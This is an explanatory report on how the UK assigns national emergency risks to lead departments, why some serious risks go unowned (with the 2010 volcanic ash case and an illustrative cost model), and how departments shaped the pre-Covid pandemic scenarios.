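# Lead departments in national risk planning and the catastrophic risks that no department owns

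## How a government assigns each risk to one department

A national risk register is a government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country could face, with a scenario and scores for each. Typical entries are floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. The register lets ministries, councils, emergency services, utility companies and charities plan for the same scenarios and compare emergencies on common scales. Many governments also put one ministry, the lead department, in charge of each listed risk. Its officials describe the emergency, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, and make sure plans for it exist.

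The United Kingdom has published a risk register since 2008 and officially calls a lead department a "lead government department". Its system is the best documented, partly because parliamentary committees and a public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic have examined it at length.

### The public register and the classified assessment behind it

The UK register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. The NSRA covers deliberate threats, accidents and natural hazards. Its 2019 edition listed about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), and came in two versions, marked Official-Sensitive and Secret.

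The 2023 register was the first that the UK Government based directly on the NSRA. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In the guide, the government acknowledges that it does not publish some highly sensitive areas, or does not list them individually. Outsiders cannot work out how many by subtracting 95 from 130, because the two figures come from editions seven years apart. The government used to redo the NSRA every two years, but by January 2025, when it published its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), it had moved to a rolling process in which departments reassess risks more often.

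Each entry rests on a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of a risk that a department writes down as the basis for planning. In a method paper for the NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials ask for a "challenging yet plausible" version supported by proper background information. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning described the result as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely one. The scenario is not a forecast, but where the department sets it within that range strongly affects how planners prepare. For example, a planner who expects a two-day power cut will buy different equipment from one who expects a week-long cut.

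The department then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. Likelihood has five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. It is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two for malicious acts, on the grounds that threats from people change faster. Impact has five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and the score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Its impact is scored as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, the second-highest band. In UK usage, a catastrophic risk is one at the top level of impact. These risks include a national power outage and, since 2026, the loss of drinking water.

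All of this concerns sudden emergencies, which the government calls acute risks. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, build or persist over years. The UK Government assesses them separately and by a different method in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. However, the owner of an acute risk must now give evidence of how chronic risks could cause it or make it worse.

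### What the lead department has to do

Risk ownership means being answerable for identifying a risk, assessing it and preparing for it. The fullest public statement of what an owner must do is the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023). It sets out six duties at national level:

- Anticipation: keep watch over the risks in the department's own area, including new ones, and pick out the specific risks to prepare for.
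- Assessment: work out the possible scenarios, among them the reasonable worst case, and judge their impact and likelihood.
- Prevention: take measures that stop the emergency from happening or make it less severe.
- Preparation: write plans for response and recovery, and test them, for example in exercises.
- Response: lead or coordinate what central government does once the emergency has begun.
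- Recovery: lead or coordinate the aftermath where it needs central direction, which can mean years of rebuilding.

Anticipation and assessment feed the register. A department usually chooses, describes and scores a risk itself, and outsiders then test what it submits. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning described the process in 2021. Departments scanned their own policy areas for risks and wrote a scenario for each one. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the emergency-planning unit of the Cabinet Office, analysed the scenarios and arranged for independent experts to challenge them. The scenarios then went back to the departments, which filled in the assessment. Chief scientific advisers reviewed the results, and committees of officials and ministers signed them off. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress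 report on the previous year's plan, describes much the same process. Each risk has a lead department that assesses it, and panels of specialists under independent chairs review the work.

Local services handle most emergencies in the UK without central help. An emergency that does need central government will involve several ministries. The lead department then works out which other bodies have a role, makes sure each knows what it is, and coordinates them. It keeps that job through most crises. In the most serious ones, the government may activate its central crisis arrangements, known as COBR after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Cabinet Office then takes over the coordination, as the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book Executive Summary* explains.

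### Who gets which risk

The Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other ministries, designates the lead departments. Together with the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury, it forms what officials call the centre of government. According to the UK Government's 2023 document, the lead is usually the department with primary policy responsibility for the risk and expertise in the area affected. For example, the department that runs transport policy leads on transport accidents.

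The same document lists who leads on what, in 46 entries sorted into seven groups, such as human, animal and plant health; natural hazards; and disruption to critical sectors. The entries are types of emergency, and they are broader than the register's scenarios because departments also have to look out for risks that are not in the register yet. Each entry has three columns of leads, one for identifying and assessing the risk, one for prevention, preparation and response, and one for recovery. A single emergency can therefore have three different leads, even before it is divided by region or consequence.

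| Type of emergency | Identifies and assesses | Prevents, prepares and responds | Leads recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of financial services | Treasury | Treasury | Treasury |
| Flooding (England) | Environment department | Environment department | Housing and local government department |
| Severe storms (England) | Met Office | Five departments, each for its own sector; Cabinet Office coordinates where effects cut across sectors | The same five departments |

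The government illustrates the rule with an easy case, financial services. The Treasury makes policy for banks and markets, so it owns the risk of their disruption at every stage and for the whole of the UK. The entry in the risk list covers every cause, from cyber attacks and software failures to problems with suppliers. The list has no separate entry for cyber attacks. Officials sorted that part of the list by the sector disrupted, so a cyber attack on banks falls to the Treasury and one on broadcasters falls to the culture department.

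In England, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) identifies the risk of flooding, works to prevent it and leads the response. The housing and local government department then takes over recovery. This division makes sense because getting water out of a town and getting families back into repaired houses are different jobs, and the second suits the ministry that deals with councils and buildings. But it also means that the department with the duty to prevent floods does not lead on the aftermath, and somebody has to manage the handover while people are still out of their homes. Flood defence is devolved, so the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each lead at every stage in their own territory, and more than one government is responsible for flooding on a river that crosses a border.

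Severe storms have a single owner only on paper. The Met Office, the national weather service, identifies and assesses the risk, but it does not run hospitals or power lines, so the list divides the remaining responsibilities among departments by type of consequence. In England the health department leads on harm to health, the transport department on aviation, railways, roads and ports, the energy department on power supply, the housing department on buildings, and the technology department on telecommunications. The storm entry omits loss of water supply, which has a separate entry under Defra. Where the government expects effects across several sectors, the Cabinet Office is to coordinate preparation and response from the outset. For recovery, the list names the same five departments but no coordinator.

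A storm is a cross-cutting risk, one whose causes, consequences or remedies fall within the remits of several departments. Industrial action is another. Its entry in the list of lead departments includes eight departments, because a strike by ambulance crews and a strike by postal workers create very different problems for the government. For volcanic ash, the Met Office identifies the risk and the transport department assesses it. For recovery after major public disorder in England, the list gives no lead department, only a note that the lead would depend on the scale and nature of the incident.

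On 26 November 2026, officials removed an older guide to the lead department's role from the web page of the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) but left the 2023 list in place. The Cabinet Office published its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) the same day, a 79-page baseline against which lead departments can assess themselves. It also covers other departments' responsibilities to the lead department when an emergency spreads into their sectors, and the Cabinet Office's leadership role in catastrophic emergencies that affect the whole system.

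### The case for a single owner

The argument for assigning each risk to one department is partly constitutional. In the UK, a department's permanent secretary, its top civil servant, answers to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament for what the department does. Assigning a risk to one department therefore makes one minister answerable to Parliament for it. If five departments were equally responsible for the collapse of a payment system, each minister could blame the other four when questioned by members of Parliament. The Cabinet Office gives "a clear line of accountability" as its reason for using the model.

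The other part is practical, because a department that runs an area day to day already has most of what preparation takes: legal powers, a budget, expert staff, and working relations with the relevant companies or hospitals. A central unit would have to borrow these or build them again. An energy official who talks to the grid operator every week probably knows more than a Cabinet Office generalist about how a blackout would unfold, and is better placed to get something changed.

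Both arguments are good, but they have limits. Accountability to Parliament works only if Parliament can see what it is judging, and the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found an unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy around risk planning. The committee reported that, in practice, the Cabinet Office and, "arguably", the Prime Minister held Secretaries of State to their risk plans, and that the Cabinet Office's secretariat could not formally audit those plans. A department may also regulate the industry whose failure it must plan for. The 2023 document includes an assurance that ownership will not conflict with such duties but does not explain how departments would avoid a conflict.

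The case for assigning a risk to the department with the most relevant expertise is strongest when the harm stays within that department's remit. Handling a banking crisis requires the Treasury's knowledge of banks. The energy department's knowledge of the grid is a good reason to put it in charge of preventing a blackout, but a much weaker reason to expect it to know how a care home copes on the third day without power.

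### When the lead is unclear

The UK Government expects few emergencies in which it is unclear which department should take charge. When one occurs, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on the most suitable department. It also coordinates the central response, and leads it where necessary, until a lead department is confirmed.

This rule is sensible for a crisis already under way, but by then it is largely too late for four of the six duties: anticipation, assessment, prevention and preparation. Before an emergency, the only safeguard against an unclaimed risk is the Cabinet Office's general responsibility for designating lead departments, and officials can designate leads only for risks they have already recognised.

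The government has also left a small number of risk types off the published list for national security reasons. A risk that is missing from the list may therefore still have a lead department.

### Three ways the arrangement can fail

After the 2023 list came out, a minister wrote in the foreword to a UK Government policy paper that the model ensures "all known risks to the UK continue to be fully owned and managed". In its July 2025 resilience plan, the government similarly committed to planning for every risk in the NSRA through the relevant lead department. Even taken at face value, these promises leave three kinds of failure possible.

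A risk may be missing from the list. Departments look for risks within their own policy areas, so it may be no official's job to propose a risk that falls between those areas or outside them all. A proposed risk may also go no further. The method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists lack of evidence as one ground for being unable to assess a risk, and this is a real difficulty with new risks. The promise about "known" risks does not cover such a case. If a risk is not on the list, it has no scenario or score, and no Secretary of State has to defend a plan for it.

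A risk may be on the list with too mild a scenario. It then has an owner, a score and a plan, but the plan is for a smaller emergency than the one that happens. This is harder to spot from outside than a missing entry, because a judgement about what is "plausible" can be wrong without breaking any rule. Governments sometimes discover such underestimates before an emergency happens. In the 2026 register, the UK Government raised its impact score for the loss of drinking water to catastrophic, after further analysis pointed to much worse effects on essential services than it had anticipated. The government reports this as a routine improvement, which it is, but anyone who had relied on the earlier score was preparing for too little.

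A scenario may also be severe enough while its wider consequences go unplanned for. A cascading impact is harm that an emergency causes in sectors beyond the one first hit. When the power fails nationally, water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications fail soon after. Under a note in the 2023 list, other departments must prepare for the downstream effects on their own sectors, but each can do so sensibly on its own and still wrongly assume that some other service will be working. Two parliamentary committees have found this weakness. In 2021 the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning concluded that the government's risk assessment failed to account for interconnected and cascading risks. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged in *Are we ready?* (2026) that current plans were largely out of date because they deal with one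 emergency at a time, not with several that coincide or trigger each other.

An orphaned risk is a serious risk, or a serious part of one, for which no department has both the duty and the means to prepare. It may be a danger missing from the list of national risks, or the neglected consequences of a risk that has an owner. A risk is not orphaned if a department has the duty and the means but prepares for too mild a scenario. Naming an owner may solve the problem of an orphaned risk, but it does not correct a scenario that the owner itself wrote. The Covid-19 Inquiry called on the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole system at once, as Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

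## Why a risk that no department claims may never be listed

### From a department's scan to ministerial sign-off

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning printed a diagram of how a risk reached the register in 2021, based on correspondence with the Cabinet Office. In the first step, a risk-owning department identifies the risk. A risk therefore gets onto the register because a department has already found it in its own policy area and accepted responsibility for it.

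Suppose officials at Defra start to worry about a new crop disease. They draft a scenario, consulting other departments, the intelligence agencies and the food industry. The scenario then goes through the usual expert challenge, scientific review and ministerial sign-off.

Roger Hargreaves, then director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that he was "pretty sure" each Secretary of State signed off the department's final return, because it was a significant commitment by the department to the rest of government (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Once a department has an entry, it has to write a plan, a minister has to answer for it, and much of the money comes out of the department's existing budget. A health secretary, for instance, has to weigh preparing for an emergency against everyday health services.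 A department does have some incentive to list a risk, since it can cite the entry when it asks the Treasury for money, but this mostly helps a department that already wants to spend on the problem.

The later checks probably catch a good deal of bad scoring. They are less suited to catching a missing risk, because reviewers start from what departments have submitted. An expert group can object that a flood scenario is too mild, but it has no draft to review if no department has submitted anything on a subject.

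Bodies outside the ministries often depend on a ministry to speak for them. Lord Robertson, a member of the committee, also sat on the governing court of Trinity House, a lighthouse authority. A senior official there had told him that nobody consulted Trinity House about the register. Hargreaves thought this quite possible, and expected that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency had taken part through the transport department. That arrangement is reasonable for shipping accidents, but it offers much less to people whose subject has no matching department. Business was little better represented. Among the committee's witnesses, only the trade association UKHospitality had discussed risk with central government.

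### Other ways onto the list

Some risks do arrive by other routes. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013) describes consulting experts in departments, in the devolved administrations and "beyond". Hargreaves told the Lords committee in 2020 that conversations with academics were used to test borderline cases and might bring in new risks. But the secretariat chose the academics, and Hargreaves saw a danger that officials would pick people who already agreed with them. Hargreaves said independent challenge was probably the highest priority for the next round. Hargreaves wanted experts to be able to volunteer information without waiting for an invitation, but said officials could not open the process to everyone with a passing interest in a risk.

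When a new risk emerged across departmental boundaries, the secretariat sometimes brought the departments together ad hoc. This was the closest thing to a way to get an unclaimed risk listed, but it worked only if somebody at the centre had noticed the risk. In 2021 the government created the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, whose work was to include scanning the horizon for emerging technologies, but the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found that there were no plans for that work to inform the NSRA.

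Parliament can also press for changes. Members of the Lords committee read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA and then privately advised two successive Paymasters General on possible amendments, an opportunity few outsiders get.

The specialist panels that now review each department's assessments may well point out a gap, but it is unclear whether they could list a risk that no department wanted. A department's duty to look for new risks still covers only its own area.

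### Why no department may volunteer

A department may know about a risk and still decline to take responsibility for it. The model below illustrates how this can happen. Its figures are invented, and no government is known to use it.

Let *p* be the yearly probability of an emergency, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of that loss that preparation would avoid. The expected national benefit of preparing, per year, is

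B = p × L × r

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of £500 billion, and preparation would avoid 20% of that loss. The expected loss is £500 million a year and preparation saves a fifth of it, so B is £100 million. If preparing costs *c* = £30 million a year, the country gains a net £70 million a year on average.

If the decision is left to a department, it counts only the part of the benefit that falls within its own remit, a share *s*, and it volunteers if s × B is greater than c. When the loss is spread equally over ten departments, each counts £10 million of benefit against £30 million of cost. Each department calculates correctly and none volunteers, so the country goes without preparation worth more than three times its cost.

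With these figures, a department volunteers only if its share of the loss is more than 30%. If three departments shared the loss equally, each would count about £33 million and any of them would volunteer. If four shared it equally, each would count £25 million and none would volunteer. Whether any department claims an emergency can therefore depend on how the harm is divided among them, even if the total is the same.

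The probability matters too, as these three cases with ten equal shares show:

| Yearly probability | National benefit | Benefit one department counts | Result at a cost of £30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £10 million | £1 million | Not worth preparing, even for the country |
| 0.1% | £100 million | £10 million | Worth preparing, but no department volunteers |
| 0.5% | £500 million | £50 million | Any department would volunteer |

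The break-even point is 0.03% for the country and 0.3% for a single department. Risks that fall between the two are worth preparing for, but no department will take them on. The second figure is ten times the first because there are ten departments.

A department that estimates a risk's probability at 0.02% is right, on that estimate, to take no action on it. But a department that doesn't want to pay for addressing the risk also has a reason to accept that estimate, so an honest dispute about probability can look the same as a refusal to pay.

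Central funding can make volunteering worthwhile for the department. If the Treasury pays £25 million of the £30 million, the department's own cost falls to £5 million, which is less than the £10 million of benefit it counts. Any grant above £20 million would have this effect. Taxpayers still spend £30 million and get £100 million of benefit, but the grant moves most of the cost to a part of government that can count the whole benefit.

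The grant may still not be enough, because each department would rather another volunteered. A department that volunteers gains £5 million after costs, while one that waits for another to volunteer gains the full £10 million. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all ten departments decide separately and reason alike, they settle where volunteering and waiting have the same expected value, which happens when there is a 50% chance that the other nine all hold back. Each department then volunteers with a probability of only about 7%, and the chance that nobody does is about 46%. Senior civil servants talk to each other, so the real chance should be lower, but the possibility that nobody volunteers is a reason to name a department as well as fund one.

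The model is crude in several ways. A Prime Minister can order a department to take on a risk, so the department does not have to volunteer. Departments also do not simply minimise losses. Most of the £500 billion would fall on households and companies rather than on ministries' budgets, and officials also respond to their minister's priorities, professional pride and the prospect of blame. A department that obviously should have foreseen an emergency may expect all of the blame rather than a tenth of it, but departments have little blame to fear when none of them obviously should have foreseen it.

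Some evidence also counts against the model. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that departments took their lead role extremely seriously and that the secretariat very rarely had to cajole them into starting work. He was describing risks that already had an owner, so his evidence is of little use for judging the rest. A better objection is that the NSRA and the public register had grown with every edition. David Blagden, another of the committee's witnesses, suggested that governments lengthen the list or broaden its categories because they do not want to be proven wrong. If so, fear of embarrassment leads governments to list some risks that they would leave out on a narrow calculation of costs.

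### The ash cloud of 2010

Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in southern Iceland, erupted for 39 days in April and May 2010 and spread ash across much of Europe. Ash can damage an aircraft's engines, windscreens and electronics, so authorities closed 300 airports in 12 countries between 15 and 21 April. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, the closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion.

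British planners had no scenario for a volcanic ash cloud. Neither the 2008 risk register nor the edition published in March 2010 mentioned volcanoes. The available guidance was for pilots to avoid visible ash. It gave no safe concentration, and UK airspace stayed closed for about a week while engineers worked one out.

Accounts of the omission conflict. Sir John Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser during the eruption, told the Lords committee a decade later that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". But within a year of the eruption, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had found that the government dropped the risk of natural disasters disrupting aviation from its assessment in 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). Stephen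 Metcalfe, a member of the Commons committee, later told fellow MPs that the risk had been in an earlier version and had come out "for whatever reason".

The Commons finding is the stronger evidence because the committee investigated while memories were fresh. It also found that Beddington had not been directly involved in the national risk assessment, as the government then called it, so he was poorly placed to know what the assessors had discarded. Both accounts may be partly right. The assessors could have added and later dropped a general entry on natural hazards and aviation without anyone thinking about Icelandic ash in particular.

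The government's reason for dropping the entry is still not publicly known. Andrew Miller, the Commons committee's chair, had not found anyone who admitted responsibility by the time of the debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011). Officials may have judged the risk too unlikely, or they may have been tidying the list. In a later assessment, they merged two animal-disease risks into one because the responses were similar. Such a merger can leave a hazard without its own entry even though nobody has judged it unlikely, but this is only a possible explanation for the ash.

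Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, had told the committee that volcanologists expected something of the sort but that the message had not reached government. The Geological Society reported that some earth scientists had been giving warnings for years. The armed forces also knew about the danger to aircraft. Miller recalled being in the Caribbean with the Royal Navy when the volcano on Montserrat erupted. A helicopter pilot refused to fly any closer because even a little dust in the engines could bring the aircraft down.

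Somebody had to connect the geologists' knowledge of Iceland with the aviation industry's knowledge of engines. Miller would have expected the Civil Aviation Authority, the industry's regulator, to do this and to advise the Cabinet Office. Lord Adonis, Transport Secretary during the crisis, apparently would have expected the same. The aviation policy group SASIG (2010) reported that when the Commons committee asked him why Britain had been so unprepared, he replied that the question was one for the regulator. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, conceded in the 2011 debate that government was by no means perfect at gathering what its parts knew.

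The case fits the shared-benefit model badly. In the model, a department with a large enough share comes forward, and the transport department's share was far larger than a tenth because most of the disruption was to air travel. Airlines and passengers bore the costs, which may have made the risk feel remote to officials in Whitehall. Still, the failure seems to have come more from information not being connected than from a department avoiding a cost. A Treasury grant would have done little to help a department that had not taken in the warnings.

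The government corrected the omission quickly. Maude told MPs that the 2011 assessment contained two volcanic risks, and the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) shows that both appeared in that year's public register. Officials added severe space weather in the same edition. MPs had also found solar storms missing, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

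One of the volcanic entries covered an ash-rich eruption like that of 2010, and the other covered a gas-rich eruption on the scale of Laki, also in Iceland, in 1783–84. The gas-rich kind is far deadlier, but it drew attention only after the 2010 eruption stopped flights for a week. Scientists at the University of Leeds had modelled such an eruption and found that the polluted air could cause well over 100,000 deaths across Europe. The government used the estimate as evidence for adding the risk, according to REF's *UK Government instigates contingency planning based on evidence of potential fatalities*, a case study from the national assessment of university research. By 2013 the Cabinet Office ranked gas-rich eruptions among its four highest-priority risks.

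The Commons committee also recommended that nobody sign off the assessment until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied with the science, and that an independent scientific committee review it. Maude promised an independent scientific group in time for the 2012 assessment, and by 2021 the chief scientific adviser was reviewing the compiled entries before approval. These reforms strengthened the final review, where a scientist reading the whole list may notice that volcanoes are missing. Departments were still doing the initial search for risks.

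The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, a later entry in the register, now requires planners to allow for a scenario in which a three-month eruption causes up to 15 days of severe disruption to flights and another 10 days of moderate disruption. That is about twice as much severe disruption as the 2010 closure caused.

### Telling an orphaned risk from one judged too unlikely

Every government leaves dangers off its list, and usually with good reason. A gap in the register is therefore weak evidence of an orphaned risk. Three questions help to tell an orphaned risk from one that officials have considered and judged too unlikely:

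- Did officials assess the risk, or did it never come up?
- If they left it out, did they apply stated thresholds of likelihood or impact?
- Does any department have both the duty to prepare for it and a budget to do so?

A risk that is missing from the register is not orphaned if a department has the duty and the budget to manage it. If no department does, but officials assessed the risk and found that it fell below a stated threshold, the lack of an owner follows from a decision. That decision may be wrong, but other people can check and dispute it. A serious risk is orphaned when no department has the duty and budget to manage it and either nobody assessed it or somebody removed it without giving a reason.

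The Cabinet Office set a good example in 2013 by stating which risks it had excluded and why, so that an expert with new evidence would know what to challenge. Its classified assessment then covered about 80 types of emergency. About 40 more were on a reserve list because they did not meet the legal definition of an emergency but might do so later. Officials had also considered asteroid strikes on populated areas of the UK, significant earthquakes in the UK, and plant disease outbreaks with serious consequences for people. They left out all three because they failed the criteria on likelihood or impact, and undertook to reconsider such exclusions every year.

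By 2020 the position on objects from space was less clear. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the NSRA excluded risks below a minimum likelihood, and that a large meteor strike sat "right at the cusp". But Hargreaves said it was left out because officials could assess it and meaningfully plan for it only to a limited extent. This is a worse reason than low likelihood, since a risk may look impossible to plan for because nobody has ever had the job of trying. In the 2011 debate Metcalfe had asked ministers to explore every risk, including those that seemed too expensive or too complex to plan for, and to dismiss a risk only on scientific evidence.

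Hargreaves thought it made more sense for academics to handle some of the most extreme risks. Academics can estimate how often large meteors arrive, but they have no duty to shelter a city's population and no budget to feed it. The meteor strike is a borderline case because officials did assess it, but excluded it partly for a reason unrelated to its likelihood or impact.

Officials had assessed the risk of Icelandic ash before April 2010 in a limited sense. They had an entry on natural hazards and aviation until 2009, although they may never have considered ash itself.

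The risk does not appear to have been removed because it fell below the thresholds for listing. Nobody has publicly given a reason for the removal, and low likelihood would be an unconvincing one. By 2013 the Cabinet Office put the chance of an explosive, ash-rich eruption at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 over five years. That estimate may partly reflect people's tendency to raise their estimates after a disaster, but geologists had warned of the risk before the event, and Iceland has around 30 volcanic systems, according to the Department for Transport's *Volcanic eruptions* (2025).

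It is also hard to tell who had the duty and the budget to prepare for ash. The then Transport Secretary pointed to the regulator, which could offer little more than advice to avoid ash. The government named the transport department and the Foreign Office to lead the emergency response, but by then it was too late for them to prepare.

On the public evidence, volcanic ash was an orphaned risk in April 2010. It was an unusual one, because the government had once had an entry that covered it and then removed it. If it emerged that a classified paper from 2009 had scored the risk below the likelihood threshold, the ash would instead count as a risk that officials had misjudged, and the remedy would be better scientific advice.

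## How departments shape the scenarios they submit

### The choices open to a department

The department that owns a risk drafts its scenario and fills in the scores. It has to consult others, answer outside challenge and follow the Cabinet Office's common rules, but all this leaves a good deal to its own judgement. The best-documented examples are two scenarios that the health department wrote before Covid-19, one for pandemic influenza and one for a newly emerging infectious disease. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, examined both as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In drafting a scenario, a department has to settle five things:

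- Variant: officials group similar dangers and write one scenario to represent the group. Before Covid-19, they assumed that an influenza pandemic would represent every kind of pandemic.
- Severity: the rules for the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Above that floor, the department could choose a milder or a harsher version.
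- Countermeasures: a scenario can describe the harm with or without a government response. The influenza scenario left the response out. The 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak.
- Consequences: the department judges how far the harm would spread, and so which other departments to consult. The influenza assessment had only a short section on vulnerable groups, and nobody assessed what a lockdown would do to the economy.
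- Likelihood: for accidents and natural hazards, the owner also estimates the probability, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on its 2021 review of the NSRA.

The choice of severity affects the likelihood score, because harsher versions of an emergency are usually rarer. A department that rewrites a two-day failure as a two-week failure moves the risk up the impact scale and down the likelihood scale. Both versions may be accurate, but a minister comparing risks on a chart would see them in different places.

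Scoring a single variant can also make a risk look rarer than it is. Suppose an emergency could take five independent forms, each with a 0.15% chance in the period assessed. A department that scores only one of them puts the risk in the lowest likelihood band, below 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the five happens is about 0.75%, in the next band up. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a single scenario can mask cumulative risk in this way.

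Many people can object to a department's scores. Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2020 that departments made a "first pass" at the scores. Expert groups then checked these against a common standard, and the secretariat arbitrated when departments disagreed.

Accounts differ on when the experts were involved. The diagram printed by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning shows them reviewing the scenario before the department filled in the scores, while the Academy's diagram shows them challenging the final assessment. Both may have happened. The timing matters because experts can ask for a different emergency if they see an early draft, but will probably argue about the numbers if they see a finished template.

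### What officials might want from a scenario

Political scientists and economists have long disagreed about what motivates senior officials. The four works below set out general theories, and the predictions about risk scenarios are inferences from them.

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximise their bureau's budget because power, pay and reputation tend to grow with it. Officials know more about what their bureau's work costs than the politicians who fund it, so they can get more money than a well-informed politician would give them. A national risk scenario could help them do this. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that departments cite the NSRA in their bids and that the Treasury uses it to compare risks. Budget-seeking officials would therefore write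 large scenarios, especially ones whose remedies their own department would supply.

Patrick Dunleavy disputed Niskanen's account in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Much of a ministry's budget passes through to other bodies and does little for the people at the top. Dunleavy thought senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. They try to make their bureau a small, high-status unit that advises ministers, and they hand routine operations to others. Such officials would prefer a scenario that did not oblige them to build and run a large standing operation. They might accept an enormous emergency if hospitals and councils would do most of the work.

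In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood argues that people blame an official when they think a harm was avoidable and the official was responsible for it. Officials who fear blame try to influence both judgements. They may delegate a task, follow a procedure they can point to later, or present events in a better light. A mild scenario limits what a department can be accused of failing to do, but if a worse emergency happens, the scenario becomes evidence against the people who wrote it. Officials may be safest from blame if they copy a past event or adopt a committee's advice, however mild or severe the resulting scenario is.

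*The Blind Spots of Public Bureaucracy and the Politics of Non-Coordination* (2019), edited by Tobias Bach and Kai Wegrich, puts more weight on attention. Organisations cope with a complicated world by dividing it up, and officials concentrate on their own part. This makes them good at their work but liable to miss what lies outside it. They may also resist coordination, which takes time and can threaten their priorities. Officials would therefore probably write scenarios that resemble emergencies they already handle, and leave out harm that another ministry would deal with.

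### The influenza and coronavirus scenarios

The health department's scenarios allow a rough test, because it wrote both one of the largest on the list and one of the smaller ones. Hallett compared the figures in three successive assessments. "Casualties" here means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; casualties of half the population | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
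| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; casualties of half the population | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; casualties of half the population | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning noted that the 2017 public register put deaths from a new infectious disease at 100. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for a new infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a toll between those of the two scenarios. No scenario covered a disease other than influenza on anything like that scale.

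Part of the gap came from different assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza figures were for a pandemic that the government did little to stop, while the 2019 new-disease figures were for an outbreak that contact tracers had contained. Anyone comparing the figures would have attributed the whole gap to the diseases themselves.

The small scenario came from scientific advice. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the health department, advised that a new disease event like the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, was likely. It added that it could not yet say how likely or how harmful anything beyond that would be. The department then used SARS as the sole basis for its scenario. Hallett called this a significant error because it led planners to expect that a new disease would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic.

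The priority given to influenza has an ordinary explanation. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, from which officials estimated a 3% chance of another each year, and experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale health threat. Budget-seeking could also explain the influenza scenario, which gave the health department the country's top-ranked civil emergency. But officials who wanted a bigger budget had every reason to write a second large scenario, which would have required spending on laboratories, contact tracers and isolation facilities. A defender of Niskanen could reply that one giant scenario is enough to win the money, but then the theory fits almost any pair of scenarios.

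Dunleavy's theory fits the two scenarios better. Existing public health teams can trace the contacts of 2,000 people, but a coronavirus pandemic would have called for mass testing, quarantine and border controls, which the department would have had to build or persuade other ministries to provide. In the influenza scenario, officials took mass illness as given, so much of the burden would have fallen on hospitals and local services. This explanation is plausible, but in the chapter on risk assessment Hallett cites no official who reasoned this way.

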